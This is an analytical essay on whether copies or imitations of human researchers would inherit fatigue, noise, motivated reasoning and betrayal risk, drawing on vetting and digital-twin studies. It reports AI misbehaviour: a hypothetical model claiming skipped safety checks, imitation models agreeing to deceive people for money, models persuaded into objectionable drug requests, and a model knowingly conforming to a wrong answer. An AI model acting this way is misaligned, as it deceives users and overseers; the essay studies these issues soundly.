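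This judge has to guess how long the next case will take, whereas Danziger and colleagues said the judges in their study knew nothing about the next case in advance. But Glöckner also got a decline without foresight when he made each ruling slightly resemble the previous one and, like the original study, dropped the last 5% of cases in each session.

The size of the effect also made people suspicious. By Glöckner's calculation, it is more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect in psychology. Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* recommends dismissing the finding altogether because no psychological mechanism could plausibly produce a pattern that strong. In addition, a replication across 23 laboratories found an effect close to zero for mental depletion, the supposed cause.

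Two of the original researchers have since revisited the question with new data. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, studied 804 rulings from the same setting and found that approval fell from 60% to around 30% as a session went on. The presence of a lawyer didn't explain the decline, and they saw little sign that judges were aiming for a certain session length. They don't claim to know whether fatigue, hunger or mood is responsible, and they mention a study in which asylum judges were *less* generous to earlier applicants. A replication by an independent team in another country would be more convincing. For now, a moderate effect of case order seems believable, but the original drop to nearly zero does not.

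Advocates of automation often cite the "hungry judges" study, which found that judges granted parole less often the longer they had gone without a food break, because machines don't get hungry. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, objects that the evidence is too weak for this use and makes courts look worse than they are. The argument has a further problem if the machine is a copy of a judge, because some copies might get hungry too.

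### Would a copy get tired at all?

A whole brain emulation would get tired if it simulated the causes of tiredness, which include chemicals that build up in the brain during waking hours, the body clock, and signals from the rest of the body. An engineer might leave some of these out to save computing power or to create a researcher who never gets tired. The emulation would then no longer be an exact copy, and it's hard to predict how a brain would behave without processes it has always had.

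An imitation learned from records has no body to tire, but its records include the person's tired work. Suppose a researcher makes a certain kind of mistake on 2% of tasks when rested and 8% when tired, and did a quarter of the recorded work while tired. If nothing in the input shows how tired the researcher was, the faithful imitation mixes the two:

$$0.75 \times 2\% + 0.25 \times 8\% = 3.5\%.$$

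The imitation makes this mistake 3.5% of the time at any hour. That matches the original's average, which is all Christiano asked of a machine that lacks some of the person's inputs. But a manager who used to avoid giving the original difficult work late on a Friday has no similar precaution to take with the imitation.

The input will usually contain clues about whether the researcher was tired. If the researcher's messages have three times as many typing errors when tired, then a conversation full of typing errors raises the chance that its author was tired from 25% to 50%, and the imitation's error rate rises to 5%. A late timestamp, a very long session or the imitation's own mistakes could have the same effect. After one mistake, the chance that the records show a tired person's work rises to about 57%, and the probability of a mistake on the next task rises from 3.5% to about 5.4%. The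 error rate rises because the imitation is accurately predicting the work of someone who seems tired, not because the machine has worn out.

Clearing the conversation removes these clues, and an emulation's owner could get the same benefit by reloading a version saved on a good morning. Either way, the copy loses what it has learned since. Hospitals have a milder form of this problem when doctors hand over patients. At a Boston hospital, the night intern often didn't know the histories of patients admitted earlier in the day, and sometimes described those patients poorly on the morning round. The hospital had designed a form for passing on this information, but the interns never fully adopted it. Errors still fell overall, so the benefit of being rested outweighed the lost knowledge. In research that builds on months of earlier thinking, the lost knowledge could easily matter more. Clymer's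 simulated researchers were supposed to think for decades, which they couldn't do if someone reset them every morning.

Sleep would be a better remedy for an emulation's fatigue, because the emulation would keep its memories. An emulation running a hundred times faster than a living brain could get eight hours of sleep in about five minutes.

### Inconsistent answers

People also disagree with one another, and with themselves, for no good reason. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes noise audits, in which several professionals judge the same cases independently. In one audit, underwriters at an insurance company set premiums for the same realistic customers. Executives had expected any two underwriters to differ by around 10%, but the median difference was 55% of the pair's average, equivalent to quotes of $9,500 and $16,700 for the same customer.

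Copying one underwriter would remove most of this variation, but the original's quirks would become errors shared by every copy, so they would belong in $b$. Some underwriters consistently charge more than others, and each has personal views about which customers are risky. Kahneman and his co-authors count these stable differences as noise because a customer can't predict which underwriter will get the file. If the company replaced all its underwriters with copies of the one who quoted $16,700, customers would get consistent prices, but if $9,500 was the right price, they would all pay too much.

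The variation that remains random is within one person, from one occasion to another, and it can be surprisingly large. In one study that Kahneman has cited, software developers estimated how long the same task would take on two separate days, and their estimates differed by 71% on average. In another, pathologists assessed the severity of the same biopsies twice, and the correlation between their two sets of ratings was only 0.61, where 1 would be perfect consistency.

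Averaging helps somewhat with this kind of variation. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler, in *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), asked people factual questions with numerical answers, then asked them to guess again. Averaging the two guesses improved accuracy only about a tenth as much as averaging in a second person's guess would have. When people waited three weeks before guessing again, it improved accuracy about a third as much. The delay presumably helped because people had forgotten their first guess. A copy can forget its first guess immediately, so it might do at least as well as the people who waited, but it would still rely on the same knowledge and misconceptions.

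### Wanting a particular answer

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants, and it can happen without conscious dishonesty. It is more worrying than tiredness in a copied researcher, because rest doesn't change what someone wants.

Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, found a clear case of motivated reasoning, or something very like it, among professionals. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard measures of risk, telling some that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, and the gap was as large as 0.85 standard deviations. The gap was generally smaller on the measure that left less room for personal judgement.

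The experts were assigned to sides at random, so their earlier opinions can't explain the difference. They also had little at stake beyond a day's pay, though they may have wanted to help the people who had hired them. The result suggests that professional training doesn't make people immune to bias, and that some of the bias comes from the situation, since the same experts would presumably have leaned the other way if the other side had hired them. The deployer controls a copy's assignment, which is part of its input.

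Researchers' convictions may similarly affect their results. *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration* (George Borjas and Nate Breznau, 2024) uses an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams received the same data and were asked whether immigration affects public support for social programmes. The researchers had already stated their views on immigration policy. The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models, with results ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. Teams in favour of immigration tended to find more positive effects, and teams against it more negative ones. When participants rated one another's methods, teams with strong views in either direction got lower marks.

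This could happen without anyone inventing data, because an analyst has to choose which countries to include, which years to compare and what to control for, and many of the choices are defensible. A safety researcher deciding which test runs to exclude has similar freedom. But this evidence is weaker than Murrie's, because nobody can assign researchers their political views at random. Ideology may have pushed the estimates one way or the other, but an earlier analysis of the same experiment, which Breznau led, found that the researchers' beliefs and expertise explained very little of the total variation between teams.

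One might hope to avoid the problem by copying someone who is unusually good with evidence. Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, suggested that this could backfire. They showed about 1,100 American adults a small table of results. For some participants, it was about a skin cream. Among people who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse, while among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream looks effective at a glance, because 223 is the biggest number. In fact 75% of the users improved, compared with 84% of the others, so the cream seems to do harm. (Some participants saw the table with the labels reversed, so that the right answer was the opposite.)

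People who were good with numbers did better on this problem. When other participants saw the same figures presented as the effect of a handgun ban on crime, skill with numbers helped mainly when the right answer suited the person's politics. Among highly numerate people, those whose politics fitted the right answer were about 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics didn't. Among less numerate people, the gap was about 25 points. Kahan and colleagues argued that people accept the obvious reading when they like it and, if they are able, do the arithmetic when they don't. Some language models playing a political persona have shown a similar partisan gap.

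Later studies have not supported the claim about skill. Thérèse Lind and colleagues (2018), in *Motivated reasoning when assessing the effects of refugee intake*, gave Swedish adults a comparable problem about refugees and crime. People's attitudes affected how they read the figures, but those with higher numerical ability were *less* prone to this. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no relationship in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*. So there is no strong reason to avoid copying a clever person, but little reason to expect cleverness to prevent motivated reasoning.

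### Motives or prior beliefs?

James Druckman and Mary McGrath raise a more basic difficulty in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019), which is that motivated reasoning can look the same as an effort to be accurate. Someone who only wants to be accurate will still be suspicious of a surprising result and give less weight to a source they have reason to distrust. Two such people can read the same report and end up further apart if they began with different beliefs about which sources are reliable. Most experiments can't separate this from motivated reasoning, because people who want a policy to work usually also believe that it does.

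Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021) tried to separate motivated reasoning from the influence of people's earlier factual beliefs in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*. In three studies of the same general design, they measured those beliefs and controlled for them statistically. Political identity still had an effect of its own, which is some support for motivated reasoning. But more sophisticated thinkers did not show a stronger effect of identity. Sophistication instead seemed to strengthen the influence of their earlier factual beliefs.

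An exact copy would inherit both the original's beliefs and their wishes, and how to correct an error depends on which of these caused it. Better evidence should eventually correct a mistaken belief in someone who reasons fairly. But someone who explains away unwelcome evidence can do the same with any new evidence, so it may be more useful to change what they stand to gain.

### Asking a copy to check the work

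Suppose a researcher has spent two years on a new training method, and her company will adopt it unless the safety tests go badly. In 6 of 200 test runs, the model claims to have carried out a check that it skipped. Either the model is deceptive, or a faulty tool returned a message that the check had succeeded. The company's rule is to pause the project if the chance of deception is above 10%.

Before the tests, she put that chance at 2%, because she has often seen this tool fail. Say the results are ten times as likely if the model is deceptive as they are if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

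$$\frac{0.02 \times 10}{0.02 \times 10 + 0.98} \approx 17\%.$$

A colleague who has never seen the tool fail and who started at 20% would end up at about 71%. The two would still disagree, but both would have treated the evidence fairly and would pause the project.

Now suppose her hopes affect how she reads the logs. She searches hard for signs of a faulty tool, finds a few, and stops there. If the results had been good, she would not have checked the tool at all. She treats the results as only three times as likely with deception as without it, which lowers her estimate to about 6%. She then writes a sensible-sounding memo recommending that the project go ahead.

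Her manager asks an exact copy of her to review the decision. If she misread a log because it was midnight, a rested copy will probably catch the mistake. Asking twenty rested copies and averaging their answers could make things worse here. If their answers vary around 6% with a standard deviation of 3 points, about one copy in eleven would answer above 10% by chance and call for a pause, but the average of twenty would almost never exceed 10%. The memo doesn't help either, because its arguments have already persuaded someone with exactly the copy's judgement.

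Whether the copies share her hopes depends on how the manager sets up the review. A copy with all her memories also has two years of work to defend. A copy saved before the project began would have no stake in it, but it would know less about the tool. The manager could instead tell the copies that the company has already cancelled the project for lack of money. That would take away one reason for wanting a good result, and leave both the evidence and her experience of the tool as they were. (She might still want her work to have been sound, so it wouldn't remove every motive.)

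This test would be hard to run on the researcher herself, because she would know whether the project had been cancelled and would remember her first answer. With copies, the manager can compare the two versions. If the copies that believe the project is over say 17% and the others say 6%, her hopes for the project are distorting her judgement. If both groups say 6%, that figure may come from a wish that persists after the cancellation, or from a mistaken belief about what a faulty tool looks like in the logs. Asking more copies won't show which it is, but asking a colleague who knows the tool and doesn't care about the method might.

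## How often do vetted people break trust?

The researcher who explained away her own test results meant no harm, but other people in trusted jobs break the rules knowingly. Employers try to keep them out by vetting, which means screening people before giving them a position of trust. Anyone choosing a person to copy would surely vet the candidates too, probably more strictly than most employers do. To judge how much that would help, we need to know roughly how often vetted people break trust and whether anyone could have predicted it.

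### Scientists who make up data

Alignment researchers are the people most often proposed for copying, so this section starts with misconduct in research. Fanelli (2009), in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, pooled surveys asking scientists about their own conduct. About 2% admitted that they had fabricated, falsified or modified data or results at least once (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 4.5%, from seven surveys). In a 2021 meta-analysis by Yu Xie, Kai Wang and Yan Kong, 2.9% admitted fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

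Fanelli's review also has a much higher figure, 14%, which is the share of respondents who could recall at least one incident of a colleague fabricating or falsifying data. *Research Misconduct in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* instead presents it as the share of other researchers who had done so. The 14% is compatible with the lower figure. If 2% of scientists have fabricated or falsified data, and each respondent knows eight colleagues well enough to find out, then about 15% of respondents would know of a case ($1 - 0.98^8$).

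Someone who has invented data has a reason not to admit it, even in an anonymous survey. A Dutch survey, *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2022), used the randomised response method to make honest answers safer. In one common version, each person secretly rolls a die, answers "yes" on a one and "no" on a six, and otherwise tells the truth, so a "yes" doesn't show that the person has done anything wrong. The researchers know that about a sixth of the answers are forced to be "yes", so if 20% of all answers are "yes", they can work out that about 5% of people have something to admit.

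Of the 6,813 academics who completed the Dutch survey, an estimated 4.3% had fabricated data in the previous three years and 4.2% had falsified it. Between 4.3% and 8.5% had done at least one of these, depending on how much the two groups overlap. That is well above Fanelli's 2%, even though it covers only three years.

It may be too high, though, because the method relies on people following odd instructions. In the dice version, if 5% of respondents ignored the die and ticked an answer at random, a country with no misconduct would appear to have a rate of 2.5%.

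Kaiser, Drivdal and colleagues (2021), in *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers*, found that 0.2–0.3% of respondents admitted to fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Only 23% of the researchers they contacted replied, and guilty people may be less likely to answer such a survey, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. For the Norwegian rate to match the Dutch 4.3%, about 5.5% of those who didn't reply would have to be guilty, which is 18 times the rate among those who did. The Dutch response rate was also low, at roughly a fifth in the institutions where the researchers could calculate it. Norwegian scientists may be far more honest than Dutch ones, but it is more likely that the results depend heavily on how the question is asked. A few percent is a reasonable guess for the rate of serious misconduct, though the evidence doesn't support a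 much more precise figure.

Lesser misconduct is far more common. In the Dutch survey, 51.3% of respondents said they frequently engaged in at least one of 11 questionable research practices, which are less serious than fraud but still make results less reliable. A copy of a randomly chosen Dutch academic would have about an even chance of inheriting one of these habits.

All these figures count people, so none of them is the failure rate $r(x)$ that an exact copy would inherit. A rate of 2% could mean that one scientist in 50 cheats habitually and the rest never would. It could also mean that almost any scientist would cheat under enough pressure, and that 2% have faced that much so far. Vetting can help in the first case, because there are a few habitual cheats to find. In the second, nearly everyone will pass, and a copy of any of them would fail under the same pressure as the original.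 The truth is probably somewhere in between. Dutch researchers who felt more pressure to publish were somewhat more likely to engage in questionable practices, but they may also have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

### Employees who commit fraud

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys its members about employees who defrauded their employers. *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 completed investigations in 143 countries and territories. It can't be used to estimate how common fraud is, because it includes only offenders who were caught and doesn't count the honest employees around them. But most of the offenders had no known history of fraud. In the report, 88% had never been charged with or convicted of a fraud-related crime, only 4% had a previous conviction, and 85% had no known history of discipline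 for fraud at work.

Even the other 15% would often have been hard to spot when they were hired, because more than half of them had been disciplined only by the employer they went on to defraud. A previous employer had disciplined the remaining 45% or so, which means that a new employer who could see every old personnel file would have found a warning for about 7% of all the offenders.

Checking records is still useful, even though it misses most fraudsters because they have no earlier conviction. Employers turn away many applicants with fraud convictions, so those people don't appear in ACFE's figures. A conviction is also informative when a check finds one. If 4% of fraudsters have an earlier conviction, compared with, say, 0.5% of honest employees, a conviction makes someone's odds of being a fraudster eight times as high.

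Some fraudsters have a clean record only because nobody reported them. ACFE found that employers referred 54% of fraud cases to law enforcement, down from 69% in the 2008 edition of its report. In Security Management's *New Report Highlights Limitations of Relying on Background Screening as Fraud Prevention* (2026), ACFE research director Mason Wilder points out that a fraudster who is merely fired can look for another job without leaving anything for a background check to find.

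The figures on length of service suggest that many offenders were not planning fraud when they were hired. Among cases with a recorded loss, 10% of offenders had been with the organisation for less than a year, while 44% had been there for six years or more, and few people would wait that long to carry out a plan they had on their first day. Before or during the fraud, 45% had experienced some trouble at work, such as a poor evaluation, a refused promotion or fear of losing their job, and 29% had shown signs of financial difficulty. It's hard to know how much weight to give the last two figures, because many honest employees also have bad reviews and money problems, and ACFE has no comparison group. Some of the poor evaluations may also have been a result of the fraud.

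### Spies with security clearances

Governments vet people for access to secrets much more thoroughly than most companies vet accountants. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, analysed 209 Americans known to have committed espionage or related offences. The study comes from PERSEREC, a US Defense Department centre for research on personnel security. At least 138 of the 209 held a security clearance when they began, and 62 did not. (Many of the latter had an accomplice with access, stole documents or relied on what they remembered from an earlier job.)

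Of the people who began spying between 1990 and 2015, 37 held a clearance. Roughly four million Americans had one in 2015. If we use that number for the whole period, there was about one known case a year for every three million cleared people. This is far below the rate at which scientists admit to making up data. Some of the difference is surely real, since espionage can lead to decades in prison. But the scientists confessed in confidence, while nearly all the spies were counted only because they were caught. Herbig says there are undoubtedly other cases that the public, or even the authorities, don't know about.

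Some of the spies had decided to spy before they got access to secrets. Cuban intelligence recruited Kendall Myers and told him to look for a job in Washington that would give him access to classified information. He later got one at the State Department, and he and his wife spied for Cuba for 30 years. Edward Buchanan, a student in Air Force training, had no secrets yet when he offered to sell them to East Germany and the Soviet Union, because his clearance was still being processed.

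Others seem to have changed after they were vetted. According to DHRA, the US defence personnel agency that PERSEREC belongs to, an Army sergeant named Boone had held a Top Secret clearance since 1971. He allegedly began meeting a Soviet handler in late 1988. At the time, his former wife had a legal claim on his pay that left him with $250 a month, a problem no investigator could have discovered in 1971. The Soviets allegedly paid him more than $60,000.

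Boone's money troubles were fairly typical. In the six months before they began offending, 68 of Herbig's 209 offenders were reportedly struggling with debt, 20 had marital problems and 20 had started an affair. The true numbers may be higher, because much of this information is missing for other offenders. As with the fraud cases, though, we don't know how many loyal employees had the same problems.

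A 2013 study by the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, then the British government's adviser on protective security, examined more than 120 cases of insiders, meaning people who exploited their legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. Only 6% had joined the organisation intending to abuse their access. In 76% of cases, the person acted on their own initiative after being hired, and most of the others were recruited or exploited by someone else. The 6% figure may understate how many people try to join with that intention, because skilled infiltrators may be harder to catch than angry employees and vetting had presumably stopped some of them already. Still, it suggests that a perfect test of applicants' intentions would have prevented only about one in sixteen of these known cases.

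*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) says the purpose of personnel security is to make sure that people with access are trustworthy and remain so. It also warns that many established practices in the field are supported by only limited evidence.

### What vetting can do

Integrity tests, among the better-studied vetting tools, are questionnaires that ask job applicants about past dishonesty and attitudes to things like theft, or measure related personality traits. In 2012, Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues combined 104 studies of these tests. After correcting for errors in measuring the behaviour, they found an average correlation of 0.32 between test scores and counterproductive behaviour at work, which includes theft and unexplained absence.

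The result depended heavily on how researchers measured the behaviour. The correlation was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct but 0.15 when researchers used employers' records. Someone who admits their faults on the test will probably admit them later too, which raises the first figure. Employers never find out about most petty theft, which lowers the second. Studies by test publishers also found a higher correlation with job performance (0.27) than studies by other researchers (0.12).

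A group of test publishers replied that the analysis had confirmed the tests' usefulness. They said the analysis contained coding errors, used debatable statistical corrections and left out several relevant kinds of study, including laboratory experiments and before-and-after comparisons in companies. They also resented the suggestion that their own research was biased. Some of these complaints may be fair, but even a correlation of 0.42 would leave most of the variation in behaviour unexplained. The studies were also mainly about everyday misconduct, and hardly anyone in them had the chance to betray something important.

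Even a much better test would leave some risk. Suppose that 1 candidate in 1,000 would betray the trust placed in them, and that screening rejects 80% of those people and 5% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 candidates, 100 would betray the trust, and 20 of them pass. Of the other 99,900, 94,905 pass. The chance that someone who passed would still betray the trust is therefore

$$\frac{20}{20 + 94{,}905} \approx \frac{1}{4{,}750}.$$

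The screening cuts the risk to just over a fifth of what it was, but it also rejects 4,995 people who would have been fine. Only about 1 in 63 of the rejected candidates would have betrayed anyone.

Catching 80% is optimistic for an integrity test. Suppose test scores and people's tendency to do harm both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.32, and the employer rejects the 5% of candidates with the worst scores. The test would catch only about 28% of the 1 in 1,000 people most inclined to do harm, so about 1 in 1,300 of those who pass would be dangerous. With a correlation of 0.15, it would catch about 12%, and about 1 in 1,090 of those who pass would be dangerous.

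An employer can combine several screening methods. If a second screening were as good as the one in the example and made its mistakes independently, only about 1 in 22,500 of those who passed both would betray the trust. But someone charming enough to fool one interviewer will probably fool the next. A second method helps most if it fails for different reasons. For instance, bank records might reveal a problem that an interview missed.

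### Copying a person who passed

A deployer needs only one suitable person to copy, so they can be very picky. They could spend a year investigating a single candidate and reject hundreds of good people out of caution. This should bring the risk well below 1 in 4,750, but not to zero, and every copy would share any flaw the investigators missed.

The prospect of being copied would also attract dangerous candidates. An intelligence service that would not normally place an agent in a small research group might try very hard to do so if it expected the company to copy one of the group's members and put the copies in charge of important systems. If this raised the share of dangerous candidates from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, about 1 in 470 of those who passed the screening in the example would be dangerous.

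On the other hand, a copy that starts every task from the same saved state has an advantage over an employee, because it can't gradually run up debts, become bitter about a lost promotion or fall in love with a foreign agent. A copy of Boone made in 1980 would still be a man with nine years of cleared service and, as far as anyone knows, no contact with the Soviets, whereas one made in early 1989 would be a spy.

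We can roughly estimate how much freezing a copy would reduce the risk by combining the Bayes example with the British figures. Suppose that 1 in 4,750 vetted people will betray the trust at some point in their career, and that 6% of those intend to do so from the start. Then only about 1 in 79,000 has bad intentions on their first day. A copy frozen on that day would avoid most of the risk from later changes. The exact number is unreliable because it combines an invented rate with figures from caught insiders, but the reduction could well be large.

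In practice, nobody would choose an original on their first day, because they would have no record to go on. Waiting gives the deployer more evidence about the person but also gives the person more time to change, perhaps without anybody noticing. One way round this is to save a copy and leave it unused for several years while the original carries on working. If the original later turns out to have been dishonest when the copy was made, the deployer can delete it. Of the American spies in Herbig's most recent group, 18% kept going for five years or more, so a five-year wait would have exposed most of them. (It would do nothing about spies whom nobody ever catches.)

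A frozen copy of someone also keeps their breaking point. The 1980 copy of Boone isn't short of money, but it would respond to money trouble as he would have in 1980. Someone who controls its inputs could show it a convincing letter about a court order against its pay. For an emulation that remembers a home and a family, learning that it is a copy might be a worse shock than anything that happened to Boone, and it would learn this at the start of every task.

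An imitation trained on a person's records may not match that person at any single moment. If its makers trained it on everything Boone wrote between 1971 and 1990, it would mix the loyal sergeant with the spy, much as it would mix the work he did when rested with the work he did when tired. Its makers could leave out the later records, but they would first have to know when he changed.

A copy also loses the protection of being frozen if the deployer lets it keep its memories and build on its earlier work. It can then become disillusioned, make friends with the wrong people and develop grudges like anyone else. Clymer's simulated researchers would have had decades to do so. Speed makes this harder to manage. If a copy ran a hundred times faster than a person, an employer who wanted to repeat its vetting after every five years of the copy's experience would have to do so every 18 days.

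## Do the imitations of people built so far show human weaknesses?

An exact copy would inherit the original's weaknesses by definition. Existing imitations are far from exact, so we need experiments to find out whether they inherit any. Researchers have built rough imitations of about three thousand real people, and have given ordinary language models many of psychology's classic tests. If copying people tends to copy their weaknesses too, these systems should already show some.

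### How to imitate a particular person

The simplest way to imitate a person is to give a language model a lot of information about them, such as the transcript of a long interview or their answers to hundreds of survey questions, and tell it to answer new questions as they would. The model doesn't change, so one model can imitate a thousand people if it is given information about each one. Researchers often call the result a digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes every digital twin as lossy, because no set of answers fully captures a person.

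The alternative is fine-tuning, or training the model further on the person's own records. Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) did this in *IMPersona* with the private messages of 12 people. The model learned to produce the reply the person had sent at each point in a conversation. Friends, relatives and other acquaintances then chatted by text for three minutes with either the real person or an imitation. They took the best fine-tuned imitation for the person in 44% of chats, compared with 25% for the best imitation that used only instructions and examples. They recognised the real person as human only 71% of the time.

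Models that learn to write like someone from their messages don't necessarily share that person's character. When Shi and colleagues asked the models to deceive people while posing as someone else, all of them readily agreed, even to invent an emergency and ask for money. Most people wouldn't do that to their families, but the models would still do what their operator asked.

### Scoring an imitation

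Most studies test an imitation on questions that the person has answered but that were left out of the imitation's file, and count how often its answers match the person's. People don't always give the same answer twice, so researchers often ask the person the same questions again a few weeks later. If the imitation matches 70% of the person's answers and the person repeats 80% of them, the imitation's normalised score is 70/80, or 87.5%.

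A high score of this kind can be misleading, because an exact copy wouldn't get the best one. Suppose a person resists a certain kind of pressure 80% of the time, with no pattern to when they give in. On any one occasion, an exact copy would do the same thing as the person with probability

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%.$$

An imitation that always resisted would match the person 80% of the time, and would beat the exact copy because it lacked the weakness. The problem is worse for rare failures. If the person does something harmful once in 1,000 tasks, an imitation that never does will match them 99.9% of the time, and an exact copy 99.8%. No realistic experiment on one person would detect that difference, and one that did would score the wrong imitation higher.

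### How well imitations match individuals

In the best-known attempt, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered surveys and played five economic games for real money, then did both again two weeks later. The first results attracted attention because the imitations had a normalised score of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The current version of the study uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, for most of its imitations and gives the raw figures. For the games, a perfect match would have an error of 0, and random choices would have an error of 0.39.

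| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in the games |
|---|---|---|
| What participants chose most often (survey) or on average (games) | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographic facts about the person | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| Interview and surveys, with a model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% | 0.24 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

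The interviews clearly helped on the survey. The imitation with both kinds of information closed about two thirds of the gap between guessing the most popular answer and matching people's answers as well as they matched their own.

The games are more relevant to trust, because the players had to choose between their own earnings and other people's. In the dictator game, for example, one player decides how much of a sum of money to share with someone who has no say. Here the interviews and surveys didn't help at all. The fine-tuned model had a smaller error, but it did this by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves without showing how they behave when money or reputation is at stake. The imitations also tended to choose whatever earned the most, a fault researchers call hyper-rationality. Fine-tuning made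 them too generous instead.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results in *Twin-2K-500*. They asked 2,058 Americans over 500 questions and released the answers so that anyone could build digital twins from them. On questions missing from the twins' files, the first twins predicted people's answers with about 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for the people themselves when they answered the same questions again. But those questions came mostly from well-known experiments, which the model may have encountered in training.

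Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, therefore invited the same people back for 19 new studies and gave each person's twin the same questions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748. The same model scored 0.734 when given no information about the person, and random answers scored 0.629. For a typical question, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only 0.20, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence. They tried other set-ups, including several newer models, and the best reached a correlation of 0.23.

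The correlation is the more useful number for copying a *particular* person. A twin can correctly predict that someone cares more about their family than about politics, because most people do, yet be unable to predict whether they care more about family than their neighbour does. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) makes the same distinction between reproducing the pattern within one person and telling people apart.

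Park's imitations probably did better partly because the questions were closer to what the model had been told. The interviews contained the answer to about one in ten of the survey questions and gave some basis for working out another four in ten. Still, the imitations captured something individual. Those built from both interviews and surveys agreed with their own originals 73% of the time and with an imitation of nobody in particular 64%. Peng's twins, by contrast, were closer to the generic model than to their originals.

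More superficial information about people seems nearly useless for predicting what they do in experiments. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected the responses of more than 208,000 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments. Telling a model a participant's age, education, diagnoses and questionnaire scores made practically no difference to how well it predicted that participant's responses.

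Binz and colleagues also found that the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant makes it slightly worse at predicting what people do, and that the gap between raw models and assistants has grown in newer models. Reasoning tasks showed some of the largest losses, possibly because this training rewards correct answers and so removes human errors. Extra training on human experiments can reverse the loss. A developer who wanted a faithful copy of a researcher might have to use extra training to restore some of the researcher's mistakes.

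### Persuasion and political bias

Models can pick up human weaknesses even when they aren't imitating a particular person. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested classic persuasion techniques on GPT-4o mini, such as invoking an authority or getting it to agree to a smaller request first. The techniques raised its compliance with objectionable requests from 33.3% to 72.0%. In a larger follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), they had a smaller effect on three newer models that reason before answering, raising compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% across 126,000 conversations about making controlled drugs. The models' reasoning sometimes mentioned that the user was trying to flatter them.

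The rise matters more than the starting level, because Meincke and colleagues chose drugs for which the models neither always refused nor always complied. They think the most likely explanation is that human writing is full of people deferring to experts and returning favours, and that later training rewards models for being agreeable. If so, the weakness comes from people. But nobody made the same requests of human chemists, so we can't tell whether the models are more or less persuadable than the people they learned from.

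Whether a model shows motivated reasoning seems to depend on its persona (an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person). *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four political experiments with ten models that were given no persona. In the original experiments, people's opinions moved when the researchers encouraged them to side with their party. The models' opinions did not closely follow the human pattern in any of the four, and several models declined to give an opinion so often that Pate and colleagues left them out of some comparisons.

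Models given a persona behave differently. Pate and colleagues cite 2025 work by Dash and colleagues and by Cho and colleagues in which such models showed biases similar to motivated reasoning. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), models playing left-wing and right-wing people disagreed more about real political messages than models without a persona did, particularly when the messages used persuasion techniques.

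We'd expect roughly this if an imitation takes on the biases of the person it imitates, but also if the model is acting out a stereotype of a partisan. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation. It found that personas changed what models reported about themselves but didn't generally make their behaviour match. A model told to be a scrupulously honest researcher may describe itself as one but otherwise act much as before.

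### Remembering the experiment

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher et al., 2022) reports one of the earliest results, in which a language model played invented volunteers in Milgram's obedience experiment. A program described each step, let the model write what the volunteer did next, and used a second question to decide whether the volunteer had given the shock or stopped. The simulated volunteers kept giving stronger shocks under orders, much as the real ones had. This result is hard to interpret because the model's training data probably included many accounts of the experiment, so the model may have been reproducing the behavior they describe. On general-knowledge questions, however, some of the more advanced models did not reproduce human ignorance and gave far more accurate answers than people do.

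Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested directly whether a model behaves differently when it knows which experiment it is in. He used Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several actors give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line and about a third of volunteers go along with them. One model, gpt-oss-120B, went along with the group 83% of the time when the instructions named the experiment, but never when they presented the same task as routine. In some transcripts it stated the right answer and then wrote that it would follow the group anyway. Naming the experiment made almost no difference to two other models.

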